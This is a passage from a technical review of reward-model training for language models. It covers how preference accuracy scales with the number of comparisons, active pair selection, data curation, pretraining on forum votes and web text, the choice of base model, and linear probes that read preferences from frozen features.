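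Ziegler and colleagues' results on style and summarisation fit this picture. For style, a reward model trained only on outputs of the original language model worked about as well as one that received fresh comparisons as the policy changed. For summaries, labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons 71% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the two tasks may differ because style needs so little data. OpenAI described 5,000 comparisons for style and 60,000 for summaries as required, but these are the amounts the researchers used, not measured minimums.

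The scaling law of Aouad and colleagues is also evidence against a small k. Under the assumptions above, the scores from a model with 50 features would have a correlation of 0.91 with the true scores after 600 comparisons, and 0.99 after 10,000. The reward from best-of-N selection is roughly proportional to this correlation, so it would almost stop growing after 10,000 comparisons, but the measured peak kept rising up to 300,000. However, their theory produces a similar curve when outputs share no features, so the curve's shape alone doesn't show that a long tail exists.

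A slow, steady rise could have other explanations. After one pass at a low learning rate, a model may not have finished learning from the labels it has seen, and each extra comparison also adds a training step. New comparisons often bring new topics. Fine-tuning can also change the features, so there may be no fixed k. Three doublings are also a short range, and distinguishing gains of 1.7, 1.0 and 0.6 points from three gains of 1.1 requires accuracy figures reliable to a few tenths of a point. The evidence against 50 features is therefore strong for summaries, but the evidence for a long tail over a thousand or so features is only suggestive.

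### Choosing which outputs to compare

When accuracy grows logarithmically with the number of comparisons, even a large saving in labels raises accuracy only modestly. By the formula of Bai and colleagues, a method that needs 30% fewer comparisons raises accuracy by about half a percentage point at a fixed labeling budget, and one that needs 90% fewer raises it by 3.5 points. These savings still matter a great deal to whoever pays for the labels, and they don't require a better base model.

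Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report the largest saving. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their method matched a policy trained in the usual way on 200,000. The standard method collects all its comparisons from the initial policy, trains a reward model once, and then optimises the policy. Theirs updates both models after every 64 choices and selects each question as follows:

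1. The current policy writes 16 responses to a prompt.
2. A set of 100 small heads, all reading the same features, predicts which response in each possible pair a person would choose.
3. The method asks about the pair on which the predictions vary most.

In one example, the task was to classify a comment as positive or negative. The heads' predictions agreed for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a label for that pair would have improved them little. Their predictions differed most for "positive" and "Neutral."

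In terms of the earlier bounds, this method selects pairs that vary in directions where the weights are still uncertain. A random pair may hardly vary in those directions, which is why a buried feature can otherwise take thousands of comparisons to learn. But the heads can disagree only about things that the shared features represent. If the features omit something people care about, all 100 heads may agree and be wrong, and the method won't select the comparisons that would reveal the error.

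The tenfold figure reflects both better questions and continual updating, which keeps the comparisons close to the policy's current outputs. Asghari and colleagues also needed a small change to the training rule to stop the policy from collapsing partway through. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices and also judged the final policies, so the result is a win rate under simulated preferences, not reward-model accuracy. They project a thousandfold reduction in the choices needed at one million choices, but they extended two fitted curves well beyond the 200,000 prompts used for training to get this number.

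Generating more outputs per label is a simpler way to get informative pairs, and it cut the labels needed to a quarter in the earlier experiment with frozen Llama features. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* also proves that picking the best of N outputs doesn't change the ranking that the reward model learns if the rejected output is an independent sample and the judge always picks the best. In practice, developers usually take the rejected output from the same batch as the winner, so the Bradley–Terry model no longer fits exactly. The resulting error, measured by the average squared difference in margins, shrinks at least as fast as 1/(N − 1) as N grows.

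### Curation against volume

More comparisons help only if the labels are good enough. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets. In an early version of the project, they added 12 million uncurated pairs to the training data, and the resulting reward model did not beat the seed model. When they filtered the same sources, scores kept rising as the data grew. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs had a higher average score on six benchmarks than the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

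Random errors explain part of this. If a fraction f of labels is wrong at random, a comparison between two closely matched outputs carries only (1 − 2f)² as much information. At an error rate of 25%, it takes four times as many comparisons to learn the same thing. Random errors alone would slow learning but not stop it. When 12 million extra pairs bring no improvement, it is more likely that many labels share the same mistakes, or that the pairs repeat what the model has already learned.

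How the labelling was done mattered more than whether a person was involved. All versions started from a seed model with an average score of 71.0.

| How people checked the labels | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Saw only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Also saw a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also used search engines, code execution and other AI models | 74.2 |

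The same annotators worked on three different sets of pairs, whose results were within 0.6 points of each other before checking. The most careful checking procedure improved results eight times as much as the simplest. In a separate test, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, and showing those models similar examples that people had already checked added a further 0.9. Careful checking takes longer, but the paper doesn't compare the procedures at equal cost. The number of comparisons doesn't reflect this difference in effort, because a label that took a web search and a test run of some code counts the same as a quick guess.

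The choice of base model still matters when comparisons are plentiful. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained seven base models on the same 26 million curated pairs. Within the Qwen3 family, the average score over seven benchmarks rose from 70.9 with 0.6 billion parameters to 79.3 with 8 billion. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is about the same size as the largest Qwen3 model, scored 6.5 points higher, at 85.8. Reward models helped select the training pairs, so the selection may have suited one family better than the other.

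### Using the strength of a preference

A standard label records which output a person preferred but not by how much. If someone strongly prefers A to C and only slightly prefers A to B, then B is probably better than C, even though nobody compared the two directly.

Kaufmann and colleagues add information about preference strength by sorting comparisons into small groups and ranking each group from strongest preference to weakest. Training then rewards the model for ordering each pair correctly and for giving larger score differences to stronger preferences. Because only the ranking within a group matters, the measure of strength doesn't have to be comparable between people. For instance, the method can rank an annotator's quick decisions above their slow ones without assuming that everyone works at the same speed. If a group contains a single comparison, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry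 training.

In simulations where response times reflected the strength of preference, the method needed between 61% and 83% of the usual data. With real annotators, response times didn't help, perhaps because people were also answering other questions while being timed. Asking people whether their preference was slight or clear raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 points, which was within the noise. Using agreement among four annotators raised it by 3.0 points and produced the 30% saving in pairs described earlier.

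## Experiments that add pretraining before preference learning

The experiments above vary the number of comparisons and keep the starting model fixed. To measure what the starting model contributes, researchers have to vary its pretraining, then train every version on the same comparisons. They need to repeat this at several dataset sizes to see whether extra pretraining reduces the number of comparisons needed to reach a given accuracy, since a single size shows only whether it improves accuracy at that size. The additional computation and text might help even if the text contained no information about preferences. If the text resembles the test set, that may also explain part of the gain.

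### Votes and edits as cheap comparisons

Askell and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind in 2021. Between ordinary language-model training and fine-tuning on a small dataset, they inserted a stage called preference model pretraining. Its comparisons came from public records of what people had liked or rejected:

- 5.8 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The better answer was the one with clearly more votes, with a bonus if the person asking had accepted it.
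- 1.1 million pairs of Reddit threads that differed only in the last comment, where the better comment had more votes.
- 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages, before and after an editor removed suspected vandalism.

They then fine-tuned models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on seven smaller datasets. Only one of these, the summary comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues, records which of two outputs people preferred. Another, HellaSwag, tests whether a model can identify the sensible continuation of a passage, and the other five test moral judgements, such as whether an action is acceptable.

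With 500 fine-tuning pairs, the extra stage clearly raised average accuracy for models above about 1 billion parameters, but it didn't seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models gained less. Askell and colleagues also plotted the 52-billion-parameter model's accuracy against the number of pairs. On most datasets it learned faster with the extra stage, especially below about 10,000 pairs, and often reached a higher final accuracy. These curves are direct evidence that suitable pretraining can replace some of the fine-tuning pairs, at least for large models.

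The three sources for the extra stage total at most 34 billion tokens, less than a tenth of what the models had already been trained on. To check whether the additional text alone explained the gain, Askell and colleagues trained one version only to predict the preferred texts, without learning from the comparisons. It did about as well as a model that skipped the stage. A version trained only on the comparisons did better at first, but fell behind as the fine-tuning data grew. Combining both kinds of training worked consistently. They hypothesize that comparisons alone lead a model to rely on trivial cues, such as length or word frequency, while predicting text makes it keep more substantial features.

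They also left out a Reddit forum about moral disputes because it overlapped with one of the test sets. Some overlap remained, since the human dataset includes summaries of Reddit posts. But each of the three sources helped on a variety of datasets, so overlap can't fully explain the gains.

The kind of text in the rejected outputs also mattered. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the worse Reddit comment in each pair with text from a language model. Training on these pairs transferred much better to HellaSwag and slightly better to summaries, with mixed results on the moral judgements. HellaSwag's wrong answers are all machine-written, as are many of the summaries, so the model probably learned something about machine-written text in general.

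### Why good-or-bad labels transferred better than rankings

Askell and colleagues turned each pair of answers into two comparisons for training. If answer A had more votes than answer B, the first comparison ranked A labeled "good" above A labeled "bad", and the second ranked B labeled "bad" above B labeled "good". Compared with training on the original rankings, this raised accuracy after fine-tuning by about 5 percentage points with 500 pairs and 2 points with 5,000.

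The conversion discards information, because the model learns only that A is good and B is bad, not that A is better than B. The researchers suggest that this is why it helps. A model trained on rankings learns to place every text on a detailed scale, and if the new preference orders texts differently, fine-tuning has to undo that scale first. In a good-or-bad comparison under the Bradley–Terry model, any part of the score that depends only on the text cancels out, because both sides contain the same text. Training therefore doesn't determine how far one text should score above another, and fine-tuning can set that from scratch.

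One experiment tested this account on an artificial problem, training models to predict which of two symbols came first in a random order of 676 two-letter symbols. Some models first learned a scrambled version of the order, made with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps. Ten swaps move at most 20 symbols, while 640 leave only about 100 untouched. The more scrambled the earlier order, the more comparisons the model needed to learn the correct one. Past a certain amount of scrambling, it learned more slowly than a model with no earlier training. A model that had first learned only which symbols were in the top half of the order did about as well as one that had learned a moderately scrambled order.

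The artificial test supports the idea that old rankings must be unlearned, and it shows that an inherited preference can be worse than none. It doesn't prove that unlearning caused the whole 5-point gain on real text, because the good-or-bad dataset contains twice as many pairs as the ranked one, so one pass through it gives twice as much training.

### Fifteen million forum votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) scaled up the forum stage by training Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers.

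They chose Stack Exchange after training the 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. It scored 84.4% on RewardBench after Stack Exchange, 77.0% after Reddit and 69.0% after Quora. The topic of the questions made little difference. The model scored 83.3% after training only on the mathematics site, and 85.7% after training only on the 170 or so smaller sites, which cover neither mathematics nor programming. Since votes on mathematical answers were nearly as useful as votes on other topics, the comparisons are probably teaching the model to use general features of quality that it had already learned.

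The researchers then followed the loss on 12 test sets as the forum data grew. The results fell into three groups.

| Type of test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting well-written answers that are wrong or off-topic (3 sets) | Improved steadily | Improved steadily | Improved steadily |
| Choosing verifiably correct answers (6 sets) | No improvement | Weak improvement on some, worse on others | Improved on all |
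| Matching the preferences of chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4 (3 sets) | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

The middle row is consistent with the earlier finding that small models gain little from the extra pretraining stage. The largest model learned to recognise correct code and mathematics from the same votes that produced no measurable improvement on either in the smallest model.

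### Why subjective preferences did not improve

Wang, Lin and colleagues think that style explains much of the last row. Longer answers on the forum tend to get slightly more votes, and early in training the model overestimated this effect. It was right 82% of the time when the better answer was longer, but only 57% of the time when it was shorter. Further training gradually raised the 57% figure and left the 82% figure about the same, so the model came to rely less on length. Many people who rate chatbots like long, heavily formatted responses, so a model that stops rewarding length will predict their choices less accurately, even if it judges usefulness better.

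To test this, the researchers combined the model's score with four measures of style (length and the numbers of lists, headings and bold phrases), fitting the weights separately for each test set. After this adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model outperformed the 7-billion-parameter one on two of the three sets. More forum data still didn't help, which they describe as an open question. Style explains the trained annotators' labels least well. Adjusting for it barely changed the loss on that set, but the loss still didn't fall with more training.

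Disagreement between people probably did not set the limit on the forum-trained model's accuracy, because another model in the study predicted chatbot users' choices better. The 7-billion-parameter model agreed with 62.8% of those choices after training on 800,000 forum pairs, and with 63.1% after two million. A model of the same size trained on 800,000 pairs from a general preference dataset agreed with 65.5%.

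Overconfidence could also keep the loss high, since wrong choices add more to the loss when the model gives larger score differences. But the style analysis rescaled the scores for each test set, which should remove most of that effect, and there was still no improvement. The most likely explanation, which Wang, Lin and colleagues also suggest, is that forum voters and chatbot users value partly different things, and length is only one of them. If so, extra votes from one group can't make up for missing comparisons from the other.

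### What forum votes add to later comparisons

The same study used the forum-trained models as starting points for ordinary preference learning. The table gives the results for the 72-billion-parameter model, adjusted for style. "Correct answers" is the average accuracy over five tests on which one answer is verifiably right. "Users' choices" is agreement with votes from Chatbot Arena.

| Fine-tuning data | Correct answers, without forum stage | Correct answers, with it | Users' choices, without forum stage | Users' choices, with it |
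|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 65.5% | 70.8% | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 68.0% | 71.6% | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 73.5% | 74.8% | 68.1% | 68.9% |

Pretraining on forum votes helped most when the fine-tuning dataset was smallest, as in the 2021 experiments. It also improved predictions of users' choices, although adding more forum data without fine-tuning had not. So features learned from forum votes can help predict a preference that the votes don't reflect, once the model has been fine-tuned on some comparisons.

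With the forum stage, 7,000 pairs gave better results than 100,000 pairs without it. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and sources of labels (language models labeled UltraFeedback, for instance), so this comparison doesn't cleanly measure how much the forum stage reduces the need for preference data. A proper test would fine-tune on subsets of a single dataset.

The results in the table suggest that the forum stage supplies something the later datasets lack, which more comparisons would not eventually replace. As a rough check, suppose the stage were equivalent to a fixed number of extra comparisons, and that accuracy rises by 3.5 points for every tenfold increase in data, as in the fit by Bai and colleagues. The 1.9-point gain on users' choices with 7,000 pairs would then correspond to about 17,500 extra comparisons. Adding that many to a dataset of 100,000 should raise accuracy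 by only about 0.2 points, but the measured gain was 1.8. However, the slope comes from different data, and differences of a point or so may be partly noise.

The main weakness is the baseline, which was the same Qwen model without any extra training. Unlike Askell and colleagues, Wang, Lin and colleagues didn't train a model on the forum text while ignoring the votes, so some of the gain could come from the additional text and computation. Overlap in subject matter is less of a concern because training on the smaller sites worked well.

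Fine-tuning on later comparisons can also undo some of what a model has learned. The forum-trained model picked the response without a planted factual error about 90% of the time before fine-tuning, but afterward the 72-billion-parameter version did so 79% to 85% of the time, depending on the dataset. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning easily disrupts simple features like this one. The forum stage did not consistently improve safety results at this size, perhaps because it had made the model too wary of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

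Adding the forum stage to reward model training raised the score of the policy trained with that reward model from 73.5 to 78.1 on creative writing and from 56.6 to 64.5 on code. These scores come from the company's internal tests, which follow the design of Arena Hard and so use a language model as judge.

### Comparisons from unlabelled web text

Forum votes are easy to collect, but they still depend on people. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, instead made comparisons from ordinary web pages about mathematics. They cut the text into passages and split each one into an opening of 512 tokens and a continuation of 1,024. The reward model had to score the true continuation above the continuations of other passages in the same batch. With 32 passages in a batch, each opening gives 31 comparisons, so the full dataset of about 7,200 passages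 (11 million tokens) yields more than 220,000 comparisons.

This training raised Llama-3.2-3B's score on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points. The gain was 16.1 points on mathematics and 5.4 on safety, a subject the web pages weren't chosen to cover. The baseline was the same model with an untrained head, which scores around 26%, about the same as chance. Fan and colleagues reported the highest score reached during training, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would at a checkpoint chosen in advance.

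The trained model's final score was 36.2%. Kaufmann and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 33.2% with about 580 human comparisons. The models differ in size and earlier training, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the web text replaced hundreds of human comparisons rather than tens of thousands. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions reached 57.0% with the same method.

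The gain depended on where the researchers cut the text. Allowing cuts in the middle of sentences gave the 7.7-point gain, while cutting only between sentences gave 0.8 points. Their explanation is that the freer cutting kept neighbouring passages from the same page in a batch, so the wrong continuations were on the right topic and the model had to check whether the text followed from the opening.

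They also penalised very high and very low scores, which mattered more for steering than for accuracy. Without the penalty, best-of-N selection on school mathematics problems got worse as N grew and eventually did worse than choosing an answer at random. With it, accuracy rose with N and then levelled off.

A 3-billion-parameter Llama policy solved 26.8% of problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, before training. Training against the Qwen-based reward model raised this to 42.0%, close to the 43.9% it reached with a reward model built from 26 million curated pairs. In a control that used the same Qwen model with a random, untrained head, the policy reached 39.9%. About 13 points of the 15-point gain therefore did not depend on the comparisons from web text.

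Fan and colleagues leave combining web text with human comparisons to future work. Their experiments show what a reward model can learn without human labels, but they don't measure how many labels the method would save.

### Learning to write or recognise responses

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) combines unlabelled data with human comparisons. The model first learns to write two responses to each prompt, without labels showing which one people preferred. It then learns from human comparisons to read both responses together and predict which is better, "A" or "B". The idea is that a model has to represent how responses relate to prompts before it can judge them.

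The first stage used 400,000 pairs of responses, and the second used the same number of labelled pairs. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way scored 85.1% on RewardBench, compared with 80.0% for a similar model trained only on the labels. Removing the first stage lowered the score by 3.9 points. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from label smoothing, which trains the model to give each label a probability slightly below 1.

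When adapted to summarization, the model reached 75.6% accuracy with 3,000 comparisons of summaries. A reward model trained on all 92,000 comparisons, about thirty times as many, reached 77.8%. The adapted model had already learned from 400,000 labelled pairs on general topics, drawn from a dataset that includes summaries. Much of the reduction in comparisons may therefore be due to earlier human labels, some of them for the same task.

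A smaller experiment used no general labels. Every model was fine-tuned on 5,000 labelled summary pairs, but the models saw different unlabelled responses beforehand.

| Unlabelled data in the first stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| 100,000 general pairs, with summaries removed | 67.4% |
| 100,000 general pairs, including some summaries | 71.6% |
| 100,000 pairs of summaries | 74.7% |

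Pretraining on unlabelled responses about other topics raised accuracy by 11 points from a baseline of 56.5%, and switching entirely to summaries added another seven. Overlap between the pretraining and preference data therefore helps, but pretraining can improve accuracy without it. The baseline is suspiciously weak, since it is barely better than guessing after 5,000 comparisons. It also received much less training than the other models, so the 11 points may overstate what a well-tuned reward model would gain.

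In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a different source of labels that needs no human annotation, namely which language model wrote each output. Their method, POLAR, takes two outputs from one model and a third from another, all for the same prompt. The reward model learns to score the pair from the same model higher than a pair from different models. In a second stage, people rank three outputs, and the reward model learns to score the best and second-best as a closer match than the best and worst.

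The resulting 7-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM by an average of 5.8 points in tests of preference accuracy. Its accuracy was 81.0% on science and mathematics tasks, where the strongest baseline scored 54.8%, and 85.5% on creative writing, compared with 57.9%. However, POLAR scores an output by comparing it with a reference answer, while an ordinary reward model receives only the prompt and the output. Having a good answer for comparison makes judging a new one much easier, especially in mathematics. The gains over ordinary reward models therefore combine the effects of pretraining and the reference. They are also gains in final accuracy and don't measure any reduction in the number of human rankings needed.

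### Changing the base model

Developers who can't run an extra training stage can still choose a different base model. Half of the top 30 reward models on RewardBench in December 2024 started from a version of Llama 3. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama 3 was a good default in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*. They trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters on the same roughly 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2-Preference, and tuned the learning rate for each.

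Within each of three size groups, the best model beat the Llama model by 3% to 14%. These are relative gains, so an increase from 70% to 80% accuracy would count as about 14%. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models did consistently better than Llama. Every model received the same number of comparisons, so the study shows differences in accuracy but not how many fewer comparisons a better base model needs.

Ahrabian and colleagues also compared a single model at different stages of training. Tulu 3 suits this comparison because its developers released a checkpoint after each stage. The developers started with Llama-3.1-8B and trained it first on example answers, then on preference comparisons using direct preference optimization, and finally on problems with checkable answers using reinforcement learning.

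| Starting point for the reward model | RewardBench average | Ordinary chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, text prediction only | 72.9% | 93.9% | 53.7% | 64.7% | 79.1% |
| After example answers | 84.2% | 95.3% | 70.8% | 84.9% | 85.8% |
| After preference comparisons | 81.6% | 94.7% | 69.1% | 82.3% | 80.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 93.3% | 65.6% | 83.5% | 78.5% |

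Training on text prediction alone was enough for ordinary chat. For difficult chat and safety, the model also needed training on example answers, which raised accuracy by 17 and 20 points respectively. Reward models are usually described simply as "pretrained", which leaves out this step, since nearly all current ones start from a model already trained to follow instructions.

The table also helps address whether the Llama reward model of Wang, Bukharin and colleagues was strong because of Meta's earlier preference tuning. In Tulu 3, the stage that used comparisons made the model a slightly worse starting point, so earlier preference tuning is not necessary for a strong start. This evidence comes from one model family, though, and preference-tuned models may have written some of the example answers. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the later stages slightly damage other abilities, and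 they call for more tests.

The reason one model family does better than another is harder to determine, because their developers used different data and different amounts of computation, and disclosed little about either. Ahrabian and colleagues could predict RewardBench scores fairly well from a model's size and its results on two coding tests, one safety test and one test of following instructions. The tests closely match the skills that RewardBench measures. They then used the probability each model gave to samples of code, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange to estimate how familiar it was with each source. Adding these five estimates to the original five predictors cut the average prediction error from 3.2 to 1.7 percentage points, which suggests that the mix of pretraining text matters. But they could make the estimates for only some of the models, and with so few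 cases, ten predictors can fit the scores well by chance. A controlled experiment would require pretraining several models from scratch on different mixtures of text and then training them on the same preference comparisons.

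## Reading preferences from frozen model features

After fine-tuning, it is hard to tell which of a reward model's features came from the base model and which developed during fine-tuning. Freezing the base model removes that doubt, because only a small head, called a probe, is trained on its features. If the probe can predict new preferences after a few hundred labels, the features already held the information in a form that a weighted sum can use.

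### The method and its controls

A probe can use the vector from any layer, taken either at the last token or as an average over the output. Researchers fit the probe to the labelled examples, then test it on held-out pairs.

The test on new pairs is essential, because a head with more weights than training pairs can fit even random labels. Other measures of separation can be misleading. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, found that the average vectors of preferred and rejected responses were 2.6 to 3.8 standard deviations apart. If that gap lay along a single direction, a probe could classify at least about 90% of responses correctly. Their probes scored between 57% and 78% on new data, so much of the gap probably comes from adding up small differences over a thousand or more dimensions.

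Some controls help to show where a probe's accuracy comes from:

- Shuffled labels: a probe trained on randomly reassigned labels should score 50% on new pairs. A higher score suggests that the test set overlaps with the training set.
- Random features: researchers swap the pretrained network for one with random weights. Even a random network gives different texts different vectors, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved, so a probe may still detect length or certain words. Only the accuracy beyond that comes from pretraining. The launch-pad experiment made a similar comparison, using a random projection of the screen.
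- Simple cues: a rule such as "choose the longer output" sets the accuracy that a probe has to beat.

These controls don't catch every mistake. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects errors in its two earlier versions. It uses features from Ouro, a 2.6-billion-parameter model, to predict preferences in HH-RLHF, the public release of comparisons from Bai and colleagues. The first version reported 95.2% accuracy for a small network that read both replies. But the test always put the preferred reply first, and in 76% of pairs the network favoured whichever reply came first. Reversing the order cut its accuracy to 19.2%, and averaging over both orders gives 64.7%. A linear probe had scored 84.5% because each pair appeared twice in the data, once with its sign flipped, so the test set contained flipped copies of training pairs. The second version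 fixed both errors but cut off the ends of long conversations, where the two replies differ. That made 8% of the pairs identical and lowered the probe's score by four or five points.

With all three errors fixed, a linear probe trained on 32,000 pairs picks the preferred reply 61.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% for choosing the longer reply.

### How much of a human preference a probe can read

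Galatolo and Beloucif got similar accuracy on HH-RLHF, 57% to 62% depending on the model, from only 500 labelled pairs. They argue that this is close to the limit, since two annotators agree on only about 63% of pairs. But the limit can be higher than the agreement rate, because a model has to match only one annotator's label. If the majority were the same size on every pair, 63% agreement would mean that about 75% of annotators take the majority side, and a perfect model would be right about 75% of the time. The limit would be as low as 63% only if annotators were unanimous on about a quarter of the pairs and evenly divided on the rest.

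There is some evidence that accuracy can exceed 63%. A small nonlinear network on the same Ouro features, which scored each reply separately, reached 64.9%. The formula that Bai and colleagues fitted gives about 68% for a 2.6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 32,000 comparisons, although it covers only helpfulness and their models had an extra stage of training on web comparisons. Roughly, then, a linear probe gets 12 points above guessing and fine-tuning gets 18. A linear head can therefore read much of the preference from the frozen features, but not all of it.

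A probe trained on frozen model features can reduce the number of human labels needed. Galatolo and Beloucif trained a probe on 500 preference pairs, used it to label up to 50,000 more, and trained policies on those labels with direct preference optimization. Policies trained directly on the original HH-RLHF labels needed between 1,000 and 2,500 of them, two to five times as many, to perform as well, as judged by a language model.

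A probe might also succeed because the base model's pretraining data included the dataset. To test this, the same researchers used Llama 2, which Meta released four months before Nectar, a dataset ranked by GPT-4. The probe still reached 78.3% on Nectar.

Later training can make a preference harder to read. The PRISM dataset contains judgements by people from many countries. In a pretrained Llama model, the responses these people preferred and rejected had clearly different average vectors, but the difference shrank or disappeared in the instruction-tuned version. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that alignment erases preferences unlike those it was meant to instil. The preference may instead still be encoded, but in a direction with little variance, which the distance between averages would not reveal.

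### Small models as judges of written criteria

Probes do better when they predict something more specific than which reply someone liked. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B a science question, a response and one written criterion, and trained a linear probe to predict whether the response met the criterion. They measured macro-F1, which averages performance on the "yes" and "no" labels so that a judge can't do well by always giving the more common answer.

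| Training questions | Approximate number of labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 750 | 0.767 |
| 100 | 1,500 | 0.805 |
| 250 | 3,800 | 0.818 |
| 500 | 7,500 | 0.828 |
| 1,000 | 15,000 | 0.834 |

Most of the learning happened within the first 100 questions. But each question has two responses and an average of 7.5 criteria, so even 50 questions supply hundreds of labels.

The labels come from GPT-4o rather than people. Members of the research team checked 600 of GPT-4o's decisions on a companion dataset and agreed with about 91% of them, weighted by the importance of each criterion. The probe learns to reproduce how GPT-4o applies criteria that someone has already written down, so it doesn't need to infer what a person values.

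The probe may also have gained accuracy by recognising the source of each response, since half were the dataset's reference answers and half came from Qwen3-4B. When the researchers applied the same probe to responses from two other models, macro-F1 fell to 0.741. Some drop is normal with unfamiliar text, so this doesn't prove that the probe relied on the source.

### Correctness and wellbeing

Features can also contain information about an answer that its text doesn't show. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SWIFT, which uses the features a model produces while writing an answer. SWIFT computes a score and a weight for each token from the vectors at every layer, then takes the weighted average of the scores. It has at most about 300,000 parameters, while the reward models it is compared with have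 around 7 to 13 billion.

Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT on 6,000 problems per dataset, with eight attempts at each. The labels record whether an attempt reached the reference answer, not what a person preferred. Llama-3.1-8B solved 47.2% of MATH problems in one attempt. Choosing among 64 attempts with SWIFT raised this to 62.6%, compared with 53.4% for the best ordinary reward model. SWIFT had trained on the same model's attempts at similar problems, but a 7-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned on such attempts reached only 50.2%. On the easier GSM8K problems, that fine-tuned model came within a point of SWIFT on average.

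In a preliminary test, a linear classifier using features from almost any layer predicted whether an attempt was correct with about 80% accuracy. Some of that accuracy may come from detecting easy problems rather than correct attempts. Best-of-N selection removes this confound because all the attempts answer the same problem. However, it doesn't separate the quality of an answer from the model's uncertainty while writing it, information that an ordinary reward model doesn't have.

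An early experiment on wellbeing needed almost no labels. It used pairs of everyday scenarios that people had ranked by pleasantness, such as buying a toothbrush with soft bristles or one that hurts the gums. The researchers took vectors from several language models and found the direction in which the vectors varied most, using labels only to decide which end was more pleasant. With an embedding model from OpenAI, this one direction ranked 73.7% of new pairs correctly. BERT-large, an older language model, scored 74.6% after fine-tuning on the full training set of about 14,000 pairs.

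Wellbeing was thus a prominent feature in that model. But 73.7% was the best result among several models and seven prompt wordings, some of which mentioned pleasantness and so directed the model to the quality in question. Almost everyone also agrees that sore gums are unpleasant, so we can learn little from the result about preferences on which people differ.

### Why the training pairs still matter

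A probe needs training pairs that lead it to the right direction among the many in the features. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained linear heads on frozen Qwen3-VL models, which process images and text. The heads learned to score a caption from the web higher than an altered copy, for instance one with a red fence changed to a blue one. The researchers used human labels only to choose which layer to read. The head for the 2-billion-parameter model has 2,048 parameters. It scored 66.9% on VL-RewardBench, a test of judging answers about images, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o.

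A better benchmark score didn't predict better best-of-N selection. On difficult questions about images, the 2-billion-parameter model's probe chose correct answers 3.6 points more often than the 8-billion-parameter model's, although the larger model's probe scored higher on VL-RewardBench. Selecting answers by the log-likelihood a model assigns them, which needs no preference training, worked about as well as using the smaller model's probe.

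In another experiment, Li and colleagues sorted the altered captions by how easily a separate image-and-text model could detect the change. They trained one head on the most detectable quarter and another on the least detectable quarter. The two heads scored similarly on Multimodal RewardBench, a second benchmark (59.7% and 60.3%), but on VL-RewardBench one was 6.4 points better at judging hallucinations and the other was 6.6 points better at judging reasoning.

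The mathematics of the head explains how this can happen. For training with a simple penalty on large weights, the best head satisfies

w ∝ average over the training pairs of σ(−w · Δ) Δ,

where Δ is again the difference between the two feature vectors in a pair, and w is on a suitable scale. The head therefore points along a weighted average of the differences in its training pairs, with most weight on the pairs it still finds hard. Two sets of pairs can produce different heads from exactly the same features.

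A preference is "already in the features" if some direction in them tracks it. Other directions track length, style and authorship, and a head trained on the wrong pairs will learn those instead. When Li and colleagues trained a head to prefer human captions to a model's captions, it scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, and picked the captions with more hallucinations. Even training on their usual altered captions did not determine how a head would respond to length. On one category of the benchmark, the head for the 2-billion-parameter model scored 99.8% and the head for the 8-billion-parameter model scored 18.7%, because one favoured long answers and the other short ones.

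The pairs that helped most with selection came from the model's own outputs, which automatic checks marked as right or wrong. Li and colleagues retrained the head on these pairs. Choosing captions with the retrained head lowered the share that mentioned an absent object by 5.1 percentage points relative to the model's default captions, but the head's score on VL-RewardBench fell to 61.5%.

Xie and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they trained the same policy against probes on models of four sizes. The policy's score started at 0.232.

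| Model under the probe | Probe's macro-F1 | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.851 | 0.588 |
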